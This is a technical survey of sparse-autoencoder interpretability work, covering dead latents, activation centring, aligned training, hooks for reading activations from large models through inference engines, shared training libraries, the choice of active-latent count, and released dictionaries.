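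Starting the bias at the right value avoids the wait. At a middle layer of ESM3, a protein model, $\gamma$ is about 8. Roughly 75% of latents there were dead after ordinary training, and 25% were dead after training with the auxiliary loss. When the activations were centred from the start, almost none were dead at any point. Calculating the centre takes only a few hundred tokens, and the finished SAE runs at the same speed. SAEs that don't subtract a bias before encoding, such as Anthropic's from 2024, can get the same effect if the encoder bias starts at $-W_{\text{enc}}m$ and the decoder bias at $m$, where $m$ is the chosen centre.

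Centring activations on the geometric median is safer than centring them on the mean. In four of the 19 models, a few tokens with extreme activations pulled the mean away from typical values. On ModernBERT, a text model, 55% of latents at one layer started dead without centring, 89% with the mean and none with the geometric median. Larger language models could have the same problem, since *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found such tokens in Qwen-2.5-7B.

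Centring also doesn't help when nearly all the variation lies along a few directions, because latents that happen to point that way win every time. In Evo1, a genome model, four of 4,096 directions hold 99% of the variance. The next table gives the share of latents that never make the top 64 at initialization, at the layer of each model where centring worked worst:

| Model | Trained on | Untreated | Centred | Whitened |
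|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Text | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| ModernBERT | Text | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaFold3 | Protein structures | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| ESM3 | Proteins | 99% | 21% | 0% |
| DINOv3-7B | Images | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Evo1 | Genomes | 96% | 73% | 0% |

Whitening rotates and rescales the activations so that every direction varies equally. It left no dead latents at initialization, but it changes what the SAE learns to reconstruct, because directions with almost no variance then count as much as those with the most. Simon and colleagues recommend it when the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that share the variance, is below about 2% of the activation's width. That threshold is cautious, since three of their models fell below it and still had less than 3% dead latents after centring alone.

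### Aligned training

*Aligned Training*, the other paper from May 2026, requires the inner product of each latent's encoder row $w$ and decoder column $d$ to equal one throughout training. The idea comes from a case with one latent, one activation $x$ and no bias. If reconstruction is perfect, $x = (w \cdot x)\,d$, so $x$ is a multiple of $d$, and therefore $w \cdot d = 1$. In existing SAEs, this inner product is near one for many latents and near zero for many others, and those near zero tend to be harder to interpret.

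To enforce the rule, the trainer learns a free vector $a_i$ for each latent and computes the encoder row from it:

$$w_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i\cdot d_i}{\|d_i\|^2}\,d_i$$

If $d_i = (1, 0)$ and $a_i = (0.2, 0.5)$, the encoder row becomes $(1, 0.5)$, whose inner product with $d_i$ is one. The method has no settings to tune. It constrains the encoder less than weight tying, which permanently fixes the encoder as the decoder's transpose. In the paper's tests, weight tying also reduced the number of dead latents but made reconstruction worse.

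*Aligned Training* compares SAEs with 4,000 to 65,000 latents, mostly trained on 50 million tokens, on one layer each of Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. With 4,000 latents, about 20% were dead in standard ReLU SAEs and almost none in aligned ones, which also reconstructed the activations better. Aligned training also reduced dead latents in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, and in a run of 500 million tokens. It was also combined with p-annealing, which gradually changes the sparsity penalty from the sum of the latents' values towards the number of active latents. On Pythia, about 27% of latents were dead with p-annealing alone, and almost none with both methods.

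These results are promising, but the baselines were weak. The paper lists no resampling or ghost gradients for its ReLU baselines, and it doesn't report whether the TopK baselines used the auxiliary loss. Its main evidence that the latents are also more useful is a SAEBench test that Chanin's audit advises against using. The constraint doesn't remove a constant shift, because a latent can satisfy it and still point away from the mean activation. A test on ESM3 or AlphaFold3 would show whether aligned SAEs also need centring.

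### Very sparse SAEs on a weather model

Standard remedies can fall short even when applied as published. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained TopK SAEs on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, which represents the atmosphere as 40,962 points. Forty years of weather at six-hour intervals gave them 2.39 billion activations per layer. They varied the dictionary size from 2,048 to 16,384 latents and the number of active latents from 16 to 256, and used OpenAI's auxiliary loss with its usual settings of 512 and 1/32.

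The sparser SAEs took much longer to revive their dead latents, particularly those with large dictionaries, and some never revived all of them. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest changing the settings of the auxiliary loss. They couldn't train for longer because they had decided not to use any activation twice.

A constant shift could be part of the cause. With $\gamma = 4$, Simon and colleagues' formula predicts that 53% of latents start dead when 256 of 2,048 are active, and 98% when 16 of 16,384 are active. But MacMillan and Ouellette didn't measure $\gamma$, so the shift's role is a guess.

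Their threshold for dead latents may have caused trouble too. They called a latent dead if it stayed inactive for 5 million activations, which cover only about 30 days of global weather. If the data arrived in date order, a latent for a seasonal pattern could count as dead for much of the year, and the auxiliary loss would push it towards something else. The paper doesn't say whether they shuffled the data.

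### Default settings or diagnosis

The problem of dead latents is nearly solved for small dictionaries on language models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on the middle layer of every language model they tried. Someone training an SAE can start the bias at the geometric median, copy the decoder's directions into the encoder and add the auxiliary loss without knowing which of these steps the model needs.

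Other kinds of models need a diagnosis first. Computing $\gamma$ and the effective rank takes one pass over a batch of activations, so a coding agent could do it before each run. The agent would need to know to rescale each token before measuring, a step that the formula for $\gamma$ doesn't show. Some tokens have much larger activations than others, which inflates the standard deviations. Without rescaling, $\gamma$ had a correlation of −0.61 with latent death across the layers of DINOv3-7B, and someone relying on it would have treated the wrong layers.

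Neither the defaults nor the diagnosis fully covers very large dictionaries. Anthropic's three dictionaries used a ReLU and were trained at the same site, so they had the same $\gamma$. The formula for ReLU doesn't include dictionary size, so it predicts the same share of dead latents at the start for all three, yet the larger ones ended with far higher shares. Similarly, GPT-2 dictionaries had almost no dead latents at a size of 8,192 latents, but up to 90% at 2 million without remedies. Something other than the mean must kill latents in large dictionaries or keep them from reviving.

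Training can kill latents that were active at the start. Simon and colleagues started one ReLU SAE with no dead latents, and under the strongest sparsity penalty about 80% died. Too high a learning rate had a similar effect. They also cite earlier work on the Adam optimizer, whose running averages go stale while a latent is inactive. When the latent activates again, it can get such a large update that it becomes inactive once more. A team training millions of latents still has to watch the death rate during the run and adjust settings such as the sparsity penalty and learning rate, and each failed attempt uses a lot of compute.

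### What the death rate says about quality

Reviving latents can make a dictionary more useful. Simon and colleagues checked how many of 187 known biological concepts had a matching latent in SAEs trained on ESM3. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents matched 100, while an uncentred one with 8,192 matched 73. They chose concepts that SAEs on a related model had already found to some degree, so the test may miss concepts that are harder to find.

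A low death rate alone is weak evidence that an SAE is good, because it is easy to lower the rate while making the SAE worse in other ways. When Simon and colleagues trained centred JumpReLU SAEs on Evo1 and AlphaFold3, none of the latents were dead, but more than 640 were active at a time instead of the intended 64, so the SAEs lacked the sparsity that is supposed to make latents interpretable. On ESM3, rescaling every token's activation vector to the same length cut the death rate from about 75% to 20%, but the SAE matched fewer biological concepts than one trained without rescaling.

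A dictionary with many dead latents can still be valuable. The 34-million-latent dictionary had the highest proportion of dead latents of the three, yet it contains Anthropic's best-known latent, which activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

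## Reading activations out of large models

Centring, compression and every remedy for dead latents depend on reading activations from the intended place in the language model. A researcher can do this in a few lines of code when the model is small and runs on one GPU. It is harder with large models because they occupy many GPUs and the software that runs them fast enough usually has no built-in way to read activations.

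### How a hook works

PyTorch, the framework behind most open language models, builds a model from nested parts called modules. Each layer is a module, and so are the attention block and the MLP inside it. A forward hook is a function that the researcher attaches to a module. When the module finishes its computation, PyTorch calls the function and gives it the module's input and output. In simplified code:

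```
saved = []

def hook(module, inputs, output):
    hidden = output[0] if output is a tuple, else output
    saved.append(copy of hidden)       # read
    hidden[:, -1] += 4 * direction     # change

handle = model.layers[16].register_forward_hook(hook)
model(tokens)
handle.remove()
```

The model runs normally until layer 16 finishes. `hidden` then contains one vector for every token in the batch. The hook saves a copy, then adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the last token's vector in each text, and layer 17 continues from the changed vectors. Researchers use this kind of change, called steering, to test what a latent does, but SAE training needs only the line that saves the copy.

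Small mistakes in this code have large effects. If the hook saves `hidden` itself instead of a copy, the change on the next line also alters the saved activations. If the researcher forgets the last line, the hook stays attached and steers every later run.

### Errors that don't stop the run

PyTorch doesn't raise an error for a wrong layer number or a hook on the wrong side of a normalization step. It also misses some mistakes caused by changes in the underlying software.

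Most open models run on code from Hugging Face's Transformers library. Its Llama and Qwen layers used to return a tuple with the activations as the first item. Since version 4.54 they return the activations directly, and *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) reports that this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Older code that takes the first item now gets the activations for only the first text in the batch. With 32 texts per batch, an SAE pipeline that flattens the result into a list of vectors would lose the activations for the other 31 texts without raising an error. The first line of the hook above prevents this by checking for a tuple.

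When texts of different lengths are padded at the end, position −1 is a padding token for every text except the longest. Fast inference software avoids padding by joining the texts end to end in one long list of tokens. The expression `hidden[:, -1]` then reads the last number of every token's vector instead of the vector for each text's last token.

Precision problems are harder to notice than activations read from the wrong place. Large models often run in 8-bit formats, and a dictionary trained on those activations describes the compressed model rather than the original. In Yeung's experiments, even running GPT-2 in bf16 changed which latents an SAE learned.

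### Rewriting the model or wrapping it

TransformerLens, one of the oldest interpretability libraries, originally rewrote every supported model in a single common form, so analysis code written for one model worked on all of them. But developers had to reimplement each new architecture by hand, and any difference from the original could be a bug. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls adding models the biggest pain point of the earlier versions, which supported about two dozen model families by version 2.0. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, wraps the Hugging Face code in an adapter that gives each part a standard name. It supported 48 architectures and 9,000 models at release.

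The new design also changes the activations a user gets by default. Older versions adjusted the weights on loading, for example by centring all those that write to the residual stream so that each vector has a mean of zero. GPT-2's normalization subtracts this mean anyway, so centring changes the activations without affecting the predictions. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, version 3 doesn't adjust the weights unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. Old hook names still work, so someone could load the right model, use the right name and still feed an SAE different vectors from the ones it was trained on.

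The library nnsight wrapped the original model from the start. The user writes ordinary Python inside a block, and nnsight runs each line when the model reaches the point that line refers to. In an example from *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), setting three MLP neurons to 10 makes Llama 3.1 8B complete the prompt "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". The intervention takes six lines with PyTorch hooks and three with nnsight.

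Because nnsight keeps each model's original code, module names differ between models. GPT-2's layers are under `transformer.h` and Llama's are under `model.layers`. Dumas's nnterp adds uniform names on top of nnsight and tests each model as it loads. The tests check that outputs have the expected shapes, that interventions change the result and, if the user wants attention probabilities, that these sum to one. They caught the change in Transformers 4.54 on the day it came out. Dumas describes them as sanity checks that can miss subtler bugs.

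| Tool | Source of the model code | Models | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens before 3.0 | Rewritten in a common form | About two dozen families | 20.6 s to load Llama 3.1 8B, 0.33 s for the test below |
| TransformerLens 3.0 | Hugging Face, with an adapter | 48 architectures | No loading across several GPUs at release |
| nnsight | The original, wrapped | Any PyTorch model | 6.0 s to load, 0.34 s for the test |
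| nnterp | The original, through nnsight | More than 50 variants | Minimal on top of nnsight, according to its author |
| NDIF | The original, on shared servers | Those the service hosts | No loading, but a delay for each request |

The times come from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who ran 32 prompts through each library while replacing some activations with those from another run. Once the model had loaded, the libraries were about equally fast. Dumas writes that nnsight also uses less memory than TransformerLens, but the main comparison covers only time. In all these tools, attention probabilities are slower to read than other sites if reading them requires switching off the model's optimized attention code, as it does in nnterp.

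NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, is a US research service that keeps large models loaded and runs nnsight experiments on them for many users at once. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built it because researchers were studying weak models. In their survey of 184 interpretability papers, 61% of those since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. In their speed tests, using NDIF was faster than loading and running a model oneself for models with about 3 billion parameters or more.

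A remote service suits experiments that return a few numbers better than it suits SAE training. One of the paper's tests used a network that transferred about 60 MB per second. At that speed, downloading the 29 TB of activations for one site of Gemma 2 9B would take more than five days. Users can avoid the download by running the training loop on the server, but a long SAE run would occupy hardware meant to be shared.

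Laboratories have their own tools for models they don't publish. Anthropic's Garçon lets researchers run any code at a hook on a remote cluster, according to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, but each user needs a separate copy of the model because one person's code could interfere with another's. Google DeepMind's Mishax inserts probes into a library's source code when it runs, so a team doesn't have to maintain a modified copy. This works at points that have no module to hook, but an update to the library can break the patch. The package also includes a tool for the JAX framework that turns a model's run into an ordinary loop over its internal values. Mishax has no list of supported models because it works on whatever code the user gives it, and Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have published speed measurements.

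### When a model spans many devices

Models too large for one GPU usually run with tensor parallelism, which cuts the weight matrices of each layer into slices and gives every GPU one slice. In an MLP with input $x$, GPU $g$ computes

$$y^{(g)} = W_{\text{out}}^{(g)}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{in}}^{(g)}x\right), \qquad y = \sum_{g=1}^{G} y^{(g)}$$

Each GPU computes only some of the neurons inside the MLP, so a hook there has to collect values from all GPUs. The partial output $y^{(g)}$ is more dangerous because it has the same length as $y$ but the wrong values. If one coordinate of the output is 5, two GPUs might hold 2 and 3 until they exchange results. After the exchange, every GPU has the same complete vector, so a hook that saves it on eight GPUs stores eight copies.

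For Kimi K2 Thinking, Goodfire avoided both problems by reading the residual stream just after the MLP's contribution had been summed. Steering, unlike reading, requires the same change on every GPU, because they all continue the computation.

Very large models also use pipeline parallelism, which puts successive layers on different machines. A hook for layer 40 then has to run on the machine that holds layer 40, and activations from several layers arrive from several machines.

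In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each layer has many MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. A hook on one expert gets only the tokens sent there, so its rows change with every batch and don't line up with the text. The experts' combined output has one vector per token again, and *VERS* (2026), a study of steering, steers MoE layers at that point. Access to the router is less common, and Dumas listed it as future work for nnterp.

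Hooks can't read the intermediate values in a fused kernel, which does several operations in one GPU routine and writes only the final result to memory. Optimized attention routines work this way, so they never write the table of attention probabilities to memory. IBM's vLLM Hook, a plugin for the vLLM inference engine, saves the inputs to the attention calculation and later recomputes the probabilities for the heads the user chose.

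Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, read activations from models of up to 70 billion parameters on one machine with four 48 GB GPUs. They calculate that saving one vector per layer for 1,500 tokens of Llama 3.1 70B takes

$$1{,}500 \times 80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.97 \text{ GB}$$

This is small enough for an experiment on a few prompts, but a billion tokens would take 1.3 PB. On the 8B model, the method ran up to 41 times as fast as a baseline that recomputed the model for each layer, and much of that speedup comes from avoiding the wasteful recomputation. Speeds for the larger models are uncertain because the caption of their summary table still contains a note to replace dummy values.

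### Hooks inside inference engines

Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang run language models for many users at high speed. That speed is useful for SAE work because the language model has to process billions of tokens. However, several of the engines' optimizations for generating text interfere with hooks.

The best known is the CUDA graph. Generating one token takes many short GPU routines, and starting each one from the CPU adds a delay. An engine can instead record the whole sequence once and replay it with a single command (*CoRun*, 2026). The replay bypasses the Python code that would call an ordinary hook, so the hook doesn't run. Users can turn CUDA graphs off, but *Foundry* (2026) shows that this makes text generation noticeably slower. Graphs also bring back padding, since a batch of 31 tokens may run on a graph recorded for 32.

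SAE training can often avoid this problem. The text usually exists beforehand, so the engine only needs to run prefill, the phase that processes many input tokens at once, and doesn't have to generate any text. *CoRun* notes that engines commonly run prefill without CUDA graphs, and Goodfire left out support for them for this reason. Goodfire estimates that its six-hour run on a modified version of SGLang would have taken close to a week on the same hardware with a simpler method.

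*VERS* reports that vLLM splits the residual stream into two tensors, the hidden state and the residual, which must be added to recover the full stream. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) includes sample code for reading Llama 3.1 8B in vLLM that keeps only the first item when a layer returns a tuple. If the tuple contains those two tensors, the code reads only part of the residual stream, whereas the same line in Transformers would read all of it. The error is easy to miss because the partial vector has the same length as the full one.

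Caches cause problems too. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) steered a model with hooks on vLLM, which cut experiments from several hours to tens of minutes. But when vLLM recomputed parts of its cache, it left out the steering. Reusing a cache can be just as harmful when reading activations. If two texts begin the same way and the engine reuses its work on the first, the shared tokens of the second never pass through the hook.

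Several groups now publish plugins that handle these details. *vLLM-Lens*, a 2026 post, presents one that the UK government released as open source. When vLLM joins texts of 5, 3 and 8 tokens into one list, the plugin reads the boundaries (0, 5, 8 and 16) from vLLM's records and assigns each row of activations to its request. It saves activations from only one GPU in each tensor-parallel group, because the others have the same vectors. It also discards activations for tokens that vLLM generated past the end of a reply.

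The plugin's developers timed 1,000 completions from OPT-30B, an older Meta model, while saving one layer's activations for every token. The plugin took about 20% longer than plain vLLM, but was 8.1 times as fast as Transformers, 10.6 times as fast as nnsight's vLLM version and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. The developers ran the test on the cluster where they had tuned the plugin. The test measured text generation, so the ratios may differ for SAE training, which only needs prefill. In a provisional test, a newer version of nnsight matched the plugin on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four.

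In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead build the reading or steering step into the CUDA graph, with fixed memory buffers that the graph fills on every replay. They call the slowdown small but give no figure. Users can still attach ordinary PyTorch hooks, but these only run with graphs turned off.

The software that now runs the Neuronpedia website, interp-engine, has the widest coverage. Lin (2026) announced it in *Introducing: interp-engine* with 34 standard sites across architectures. He reports more than 40 times the throughput of Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although a side-by-side demonstration on the same model was only about seven times as fast. The throughput figure probably counts many requests running together. Lin's team also compared interp-engine's outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models and found that several tools returned wrong values.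 This finding matters more than the speed, since users of those tools presumably didn't know the values were wrong.

### The largest models so far

Researchers outside the companies that built the models have now read activations from models with a trillion parameters. *vLLM-Lens* ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples with DeepSeek V3.2 (671 billion parameters), GLM-5 (745 billion) and Kimi K2.5 (a trillion). The Kimi K2.5 run took four and a half minutes on 16 H100s. Goodfire collected enough activations from Kimi K2 Thinking to train an SAE. The largest model in the earlier NDIF paper was Llama 3.1 405B.

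Both trillion-parameter projects read the residual stream, which is enough for an SAE. Transcoders and CLTs also need the input and output of each MLP, and collecting those with *vLLM-Lens* would mean adding hooks to the plugin's source code. The plugin also isn't designed for bulk collection. It keeps activations in CPU memory until a request finishes and then returns them with the reply, which works for a few hundred samples but would be awkward for tens of terabytes. Goodfire had to write its own code to move activations from GPU to disk.

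### What a new model breaks

Inference engines change quickly. Version 0.26.0 of vLLM alone contained 411 changes from 212 contributors. Plugins that depend on vLLM's internals can stop working after an update, and the *vLLM-Lens* post notes that nnsight's vLLM version supported only one release of the engine at the time. Updates to other libraries can also break compatibility. In March 2026, Forgather's *vLLM Integration Guide* warned that Forgather didn't work with vLLM because it had moved to version 5 of Transformers, which vLLM did not yet support.

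These failures are a nuisance, but they are easy to notice because the software stops. Deciding which activations to read from a new architecture is harder. vLLM supported the model Inkling on its release day, including its new form of attention, short convolution and modified shared experts. That support lets the model run fast, but someone still has to decide whether to treat the convolution's output as a separate site, and whether "attention output" means the same thing as it did in older models.

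Some newer models carry several residual streams in parallel, and interp-engine now supports these models. Training an SAE on one requires choosing between a single stream, the sum of the streams, and all of them joined into a longer vector. Joining four streams makes each activation four times as large on disk and the dictionary four times as large in memory. The right choice depends on what the researcher wants to find out, so no library default will suit every case.

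Coding agents could take over much of the adapter work. Larson is building a tool in which Claude drafts the adapter for a new architecture, and TransformerLens has a test suite that compares every adapter's outputs with the original model's. The task suits an agent because the agent can check its work against the original model's outputs. *vLLM-Lens* reports that agents could add hooks to the plugin fairly easily but struggled to reason about vLLM's internals, including the split residual stream and the reused caches.

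The reference is also harder to get for the largest models, because running a trillion parameters in plain Transformers is a multi-machine project. Engineers can instead compare the two tools on a tiny model with the same architecture and random weights. This would expose a wrong site or misaligned tokens, but not a precision problem that only appears at full size.

Researchers without specialist skills can now use nnterp or TransformerLens to correctly read the residual stream of a supported model on one machine. Plugins let them do the same for a few hundred samples from the largest open models. Collecting activations for billions of tokens from those models still takes engineers who know the inference engine. Researchers also have to choose and check the sites again whenever an architecture adds a part that the existing names don't cover.

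## What shared libraries and released dictionaries cover

A team that can collect activations still has to train the dictionary, explain its latents and display the results. Public libraries provide code for much of this work, and for some models a researcher can download a trained dictionary instead of training one.

### The tools and their tasks

SAELens trains SAEs and loads ones that are already trained. Version 6 came out on 14 July 2025, according to the *sae-lens* page on piwheels, a Python package index. It split the code into one part that runs the language model and another that trains an SAE on whatever activations it receives. SAELens' developers explain in the migration guide that this lets users train SAEs on other kinds of models, such as vision models. A team with its own code for collecting activations, like Goodfire's for Kimi K2, can use just the training part, but must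 then make sure the activations are well shuffled.

Other libraries differ in how they handle activations and multiple GPUs. dictionary_learning, by Samuel Marks, Adam Karvonen and Aaron Mueller, uses nnsight to read activations into a buffer, which it refills when half empty. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built sparsify around OpenAI's TopK recipe. sparsify trains on activations as the language model produces them, without storing them. It can train SAEs for different layers on different GPUs, but this doesn't help if one dictionary is too big for a GPU. OpenMOSS's Language-Model-SAEs can split a single dictionary across devices.

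Delphi, from EleutherAI, uses a language model to explain latents, then scores the explanations. circuit-tracer, an open library from Anthropic, uses transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show how one latent influences another on a given prompt. Neuronpedia is a website that displays latents, explanations and graphs.

| Tool and date | Activations | Shuffling | Dead latents | Several devices | Evaluation | Explanation and display |
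|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAELens, 2025–26 | Streams or caches | Memory buffer | Penalty warm-up, auxiliary loss | Not in the training guide | Basic metrics, synthetic benchmark | Through Neuronpedia |
| dictionary_learning, 2024–25 | Streams | Memory buffer | Resampling or auxiliary loss | No splitting of a dictionary | Basic metrics | None |
| sparsify, 2025 | Streams | Texts only | Optional auxiliary loss | Data parallelism, or different SAEs per GPU | Basic metrics | Through Delphi |
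| Language-Model-SAEs, 2025–26 | Streams or caches | Memory buffer | Matched starting weights | Data parallelism, feature sharding | Basic metrics | Its own viewer |
| Delphi, 2024–25 | Caches latent values | Not needed | No training | No training | Scores explanations | Writes explanations |
| circuit-tracer, 2026 | Computes them per prompt | Not needed | No training | No training | Tests interventions | Attribution graphs |
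| Neuronpedia, 2025–26 | Hosts stored examples | Not needed | No training | No training | Displays SAE scores | Explanations, search, steering |

None of the four training libraries has a disk-based shuffle like Anthropic's, and only Language-Model-SAEs can train a dictionary that exceeds one GPU's memory, though CLT-Forge can do so for cross-layer transcoders. These limits matter less than they might seem to for single-layer SAEs. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* says that training a decent SAE for a real language model typically takes a matter of hours on one A100. An A100 also has enough memory, since a dictionary of 131,072 latents at a width of 5,000, roughly the width of models with around 30 billion parameters, needs about 21 GB to train.

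### Choices that a configuration leaves open

The following SAELens configuration, adapted from the guide, is nearly all the code a user has to write to train an SAE on Gemma 2 2B:

```
cfg = LanguageModelSAERunnerConfig(
    model_name="gemma-2-2b",
    hook_name="blocks.12.hook_resid_post",
    dataset_path="...",
    is_dataset_tokenized=True,
    context_size=256,
    store_batch_size_prompts=16,
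    n_batches_in_buffer=64,
    train_batch_size_tokens=4096,
    training_tokens=500_000_000,
    lr=5e-5,
    dtype="float32",
    sae=BatchTopKTrainingSAEConfig(
        d_in=2304, d_sae=32_768, k=100,
        normalize_activations="expected_average_only_in",
    ),
)
LanguageModelSAETrainingRunner(cfg).run()
```

A misspelled model name stops the run, and so does a `d_in` that doesn't match the model's width. Most other mistakes don't:

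- Datasets of ready-made tokens only suit one tokenizer. GPT-2's token numbers go up to about 50,000, and all of them are also valid in Gemma's larger vocabulary. With the wrong dataset, Gemma would process nonsense and the SAE would learn from it.
- The buffer holds $64 \times 16 \times 256 = 262{,}144$ activations from 1,024 passages, about a quarter of a Gemma Scope bucket. That is too few to mix a dataset sorted by source.
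- For ReLU SAEs, the guide's sample penalty of 5 goes with normalized activations. Someone who copies the 5 and omits the normalization gets a different effective penalty at every layer.
- With `dtype="bfloat16"` the run uses less memory, but the developers find that SAEs often train badly in this format. They don't know why.

Version 6 of SAELens removed the option to set the decoder bias's starting value, along with ghost gradients, and the bias now always starts at zero. Simon and colleagues later found that on protein, genome and image models, starting at zero can leave most of a dictionary dead. The normalization setting doesn't help, because it multiplies all activations by one number, which leaves the ratio of mean to spread unchanged. Version 6 also opened SAELens to other kinds of models, which may need the removed option. Users who know about the problem can subtract the geometric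 median from the activations before training, but anyone who uses the SAE later has to subtract the same vector.

Upgrades can also change results. SAELens version 6 raised the default JumpReLU bandwidth, which controls how the thresholds learn, from 0.001 to 0.05, and the starting threshold from 0.001 to 0.01. A user who relied on the old defaults and moved their other settings to the new format would train a different SAE. The release notes for 26 September 2025, ten weeks after version 6 came out, list a fix to "properly convert" TopK SAEs from older versions on loading. Third-party instructions also go out of date. A guide for coding agents that Nous Research hosts still sets `hook_layer`, which version 6 removed.

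The SAELens developers warn that their defaults may not be optimal for real SAEs, and suggest copying the settings of a published SAE. This is a reasonable start, but it also copies any mistakes that were common when that SAE was trained, which may include a poor choice of the number of active latents.

### A worked case: too few active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that $L_0$, the average number of active latents per token, has a correct value, and that an SAE with a lower $L_0$ learns the wrong directions. Researchers have usually treated $L_0$ as a free choice between a sparser description and a better reconstruction.

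The researchers tested this on artificial data with known concepts. The smallest test had five concepts, each present 40% of the time, so the correct $L_0$ was 2. The first concept tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with $L_0 = 2$ learned all five exactly. The researchers started another SAE at the correct solution but set its $L_0$ to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other four concepts each picked up a piece of the first. When the researchers made the first concept tend not to occur with the others, those latents picked up a negative piece of it instead.

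Suppose concept B occurs only together with concept A, on a fifth of A's tokens. Each adds a vector of length one, at right angles to the other, and the SAE can use only one latent on these tokens. A latent that points exactly along A has no error when A is alone and a squared error of 1 when B is also present, for an average of 0.20. If the latent turns 13 degrees towards B, the error rises to 0.05 when A is alone but falls to 0.55 when both are present. The average drops to 0.15, so the loss is lower when the latent mixes the two concepts.

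The effect is large when $L_0$ is far too low. In a test with 50 concepts and a correct $L_0$ of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with $L_0 = 5$ and compared it with one they built from the true concepts and limited to the same $L_0$. The trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, and the one built from the true concepts had 4.88. A researcher comparing them by sparsity and reconstruction, as most papers do, would reject the correct dictionary. Setting $L_0$ too high also mixed concepts but left many latents correct, whereas setting it too low affected all of them.

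The direction in which $L_0$ changes during training also matters. SAEs that started at $L_0 = 20$ and came down to 11 still found the right concepts, while those that started at 2 and went up never fully recovered. Google DeepMind starts its multi-layer dictionaries with many active latents and then lowers the target, which is the safer direction.

With a real language model nobody knows the true concepts, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many latents contain pieces of the same concepts, their directions should be more alike. For $M$ latents with decoder columns $d_i$, the measure is the average similarity over all pairs:

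$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

On the artificial data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the correct $L_0$. The researchers then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at a range of $L_0$ values. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply when $L_0$ fell below about 200. Sparse probing on more than 100 tasks also worked best at an $L_0$ near 200.

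The two measures agree well enough to suggest that low $L_0$ settings do damage, but they don't identify one right value. At one Gemma layer, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range. At another, an $L_0$ of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values. It is quick to calculate, but the user has to train several SAEs first because the result is only meaningful when compared across them.

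Common settings for the number of active latents are well below 200. SAELens defaults to $k = 100$, even though Chanin is its main developer. Google DeepMind recommends Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with 30 to 60 active latents for most people, and the "big" setting in that release is 90 to 150. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced Qwen 3 SAEs on Neuronpedia, three of which have "l0-80" in their names. These may all be too sparse, but the evidence for 200 comes from two small models, and the right number could differ with the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. Gemma Scope 2 also used a different loss. People may keep choosing low values because a shorter list of active latents is easier to read.

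### Explaining and displaying latents

Delphi and Neuronpedia both label latents automatically. In June 2025 Neuronpedia added a method that produces more concise labels and gives the explaining model the output tokens that the latent promotes. Labelling now takes little specialist work for ordinary text, although labels can still be too broad.

Models trained on unusual data need extra work. OpenAI trained a small model only on Python code, and the existing explainers gave its neurons labels like "snippets of code". The Neuronpedia team wrote a new explainer, described in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), that gave labels such as "for loop and its iterable". The team also had to clean the example code, because comments and variable names contained words that the model had never seen in training.

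The usual average of explanation scores can mislead because it gives every latent the same weight, however often it activates. Suppose a dictionary has 990 clear latents that each activate on 0.1% of tokens and 10 meaningless ones that each activate on half of tokens. By the usual average, 99% of the latents are interpretable, but a typical token activates about five meaningless latents and only one clear one. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore experimented with weighting each latent's score by how often it activates. Gemma Scope 2 later added a training penalty to prevent latents from activating so often.

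Even maintained displays can contain errors that are easy to mistake for data. In June 2026, Neuronpedia launched a viewer for attention heads that misnumbered the layers of Qwen 3.5, in which only every fourth layer has full attention. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) reported a correction a month later. Any layer number noted from the viewer before the correction would have been wrong.

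### Using dictionaries that others have trained

The SAELens developers expect most of their users to load SAEs without training any. For a model with a good release, loading SAEs avoids the work of storing activations, splitting dictionaries and reviving latents.

| Release | Date | Models | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 2024 | Gemma 2 | Three sites at every layer of the 2B and 9B models |
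| Llama Scope | 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Four sites at every layer |
| Goodfire | January 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B | One layer each |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Ten Gemma 3 models | Three sites and transcoders at every layer |
| Qwen-Scope | 2026 | Seven Qwen models | Residual stream at every layer |
| Neuronpedia's additions | June 2026 | 14 models, including Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and Qwen 3.5 | Mostly one layer each, residual stream |

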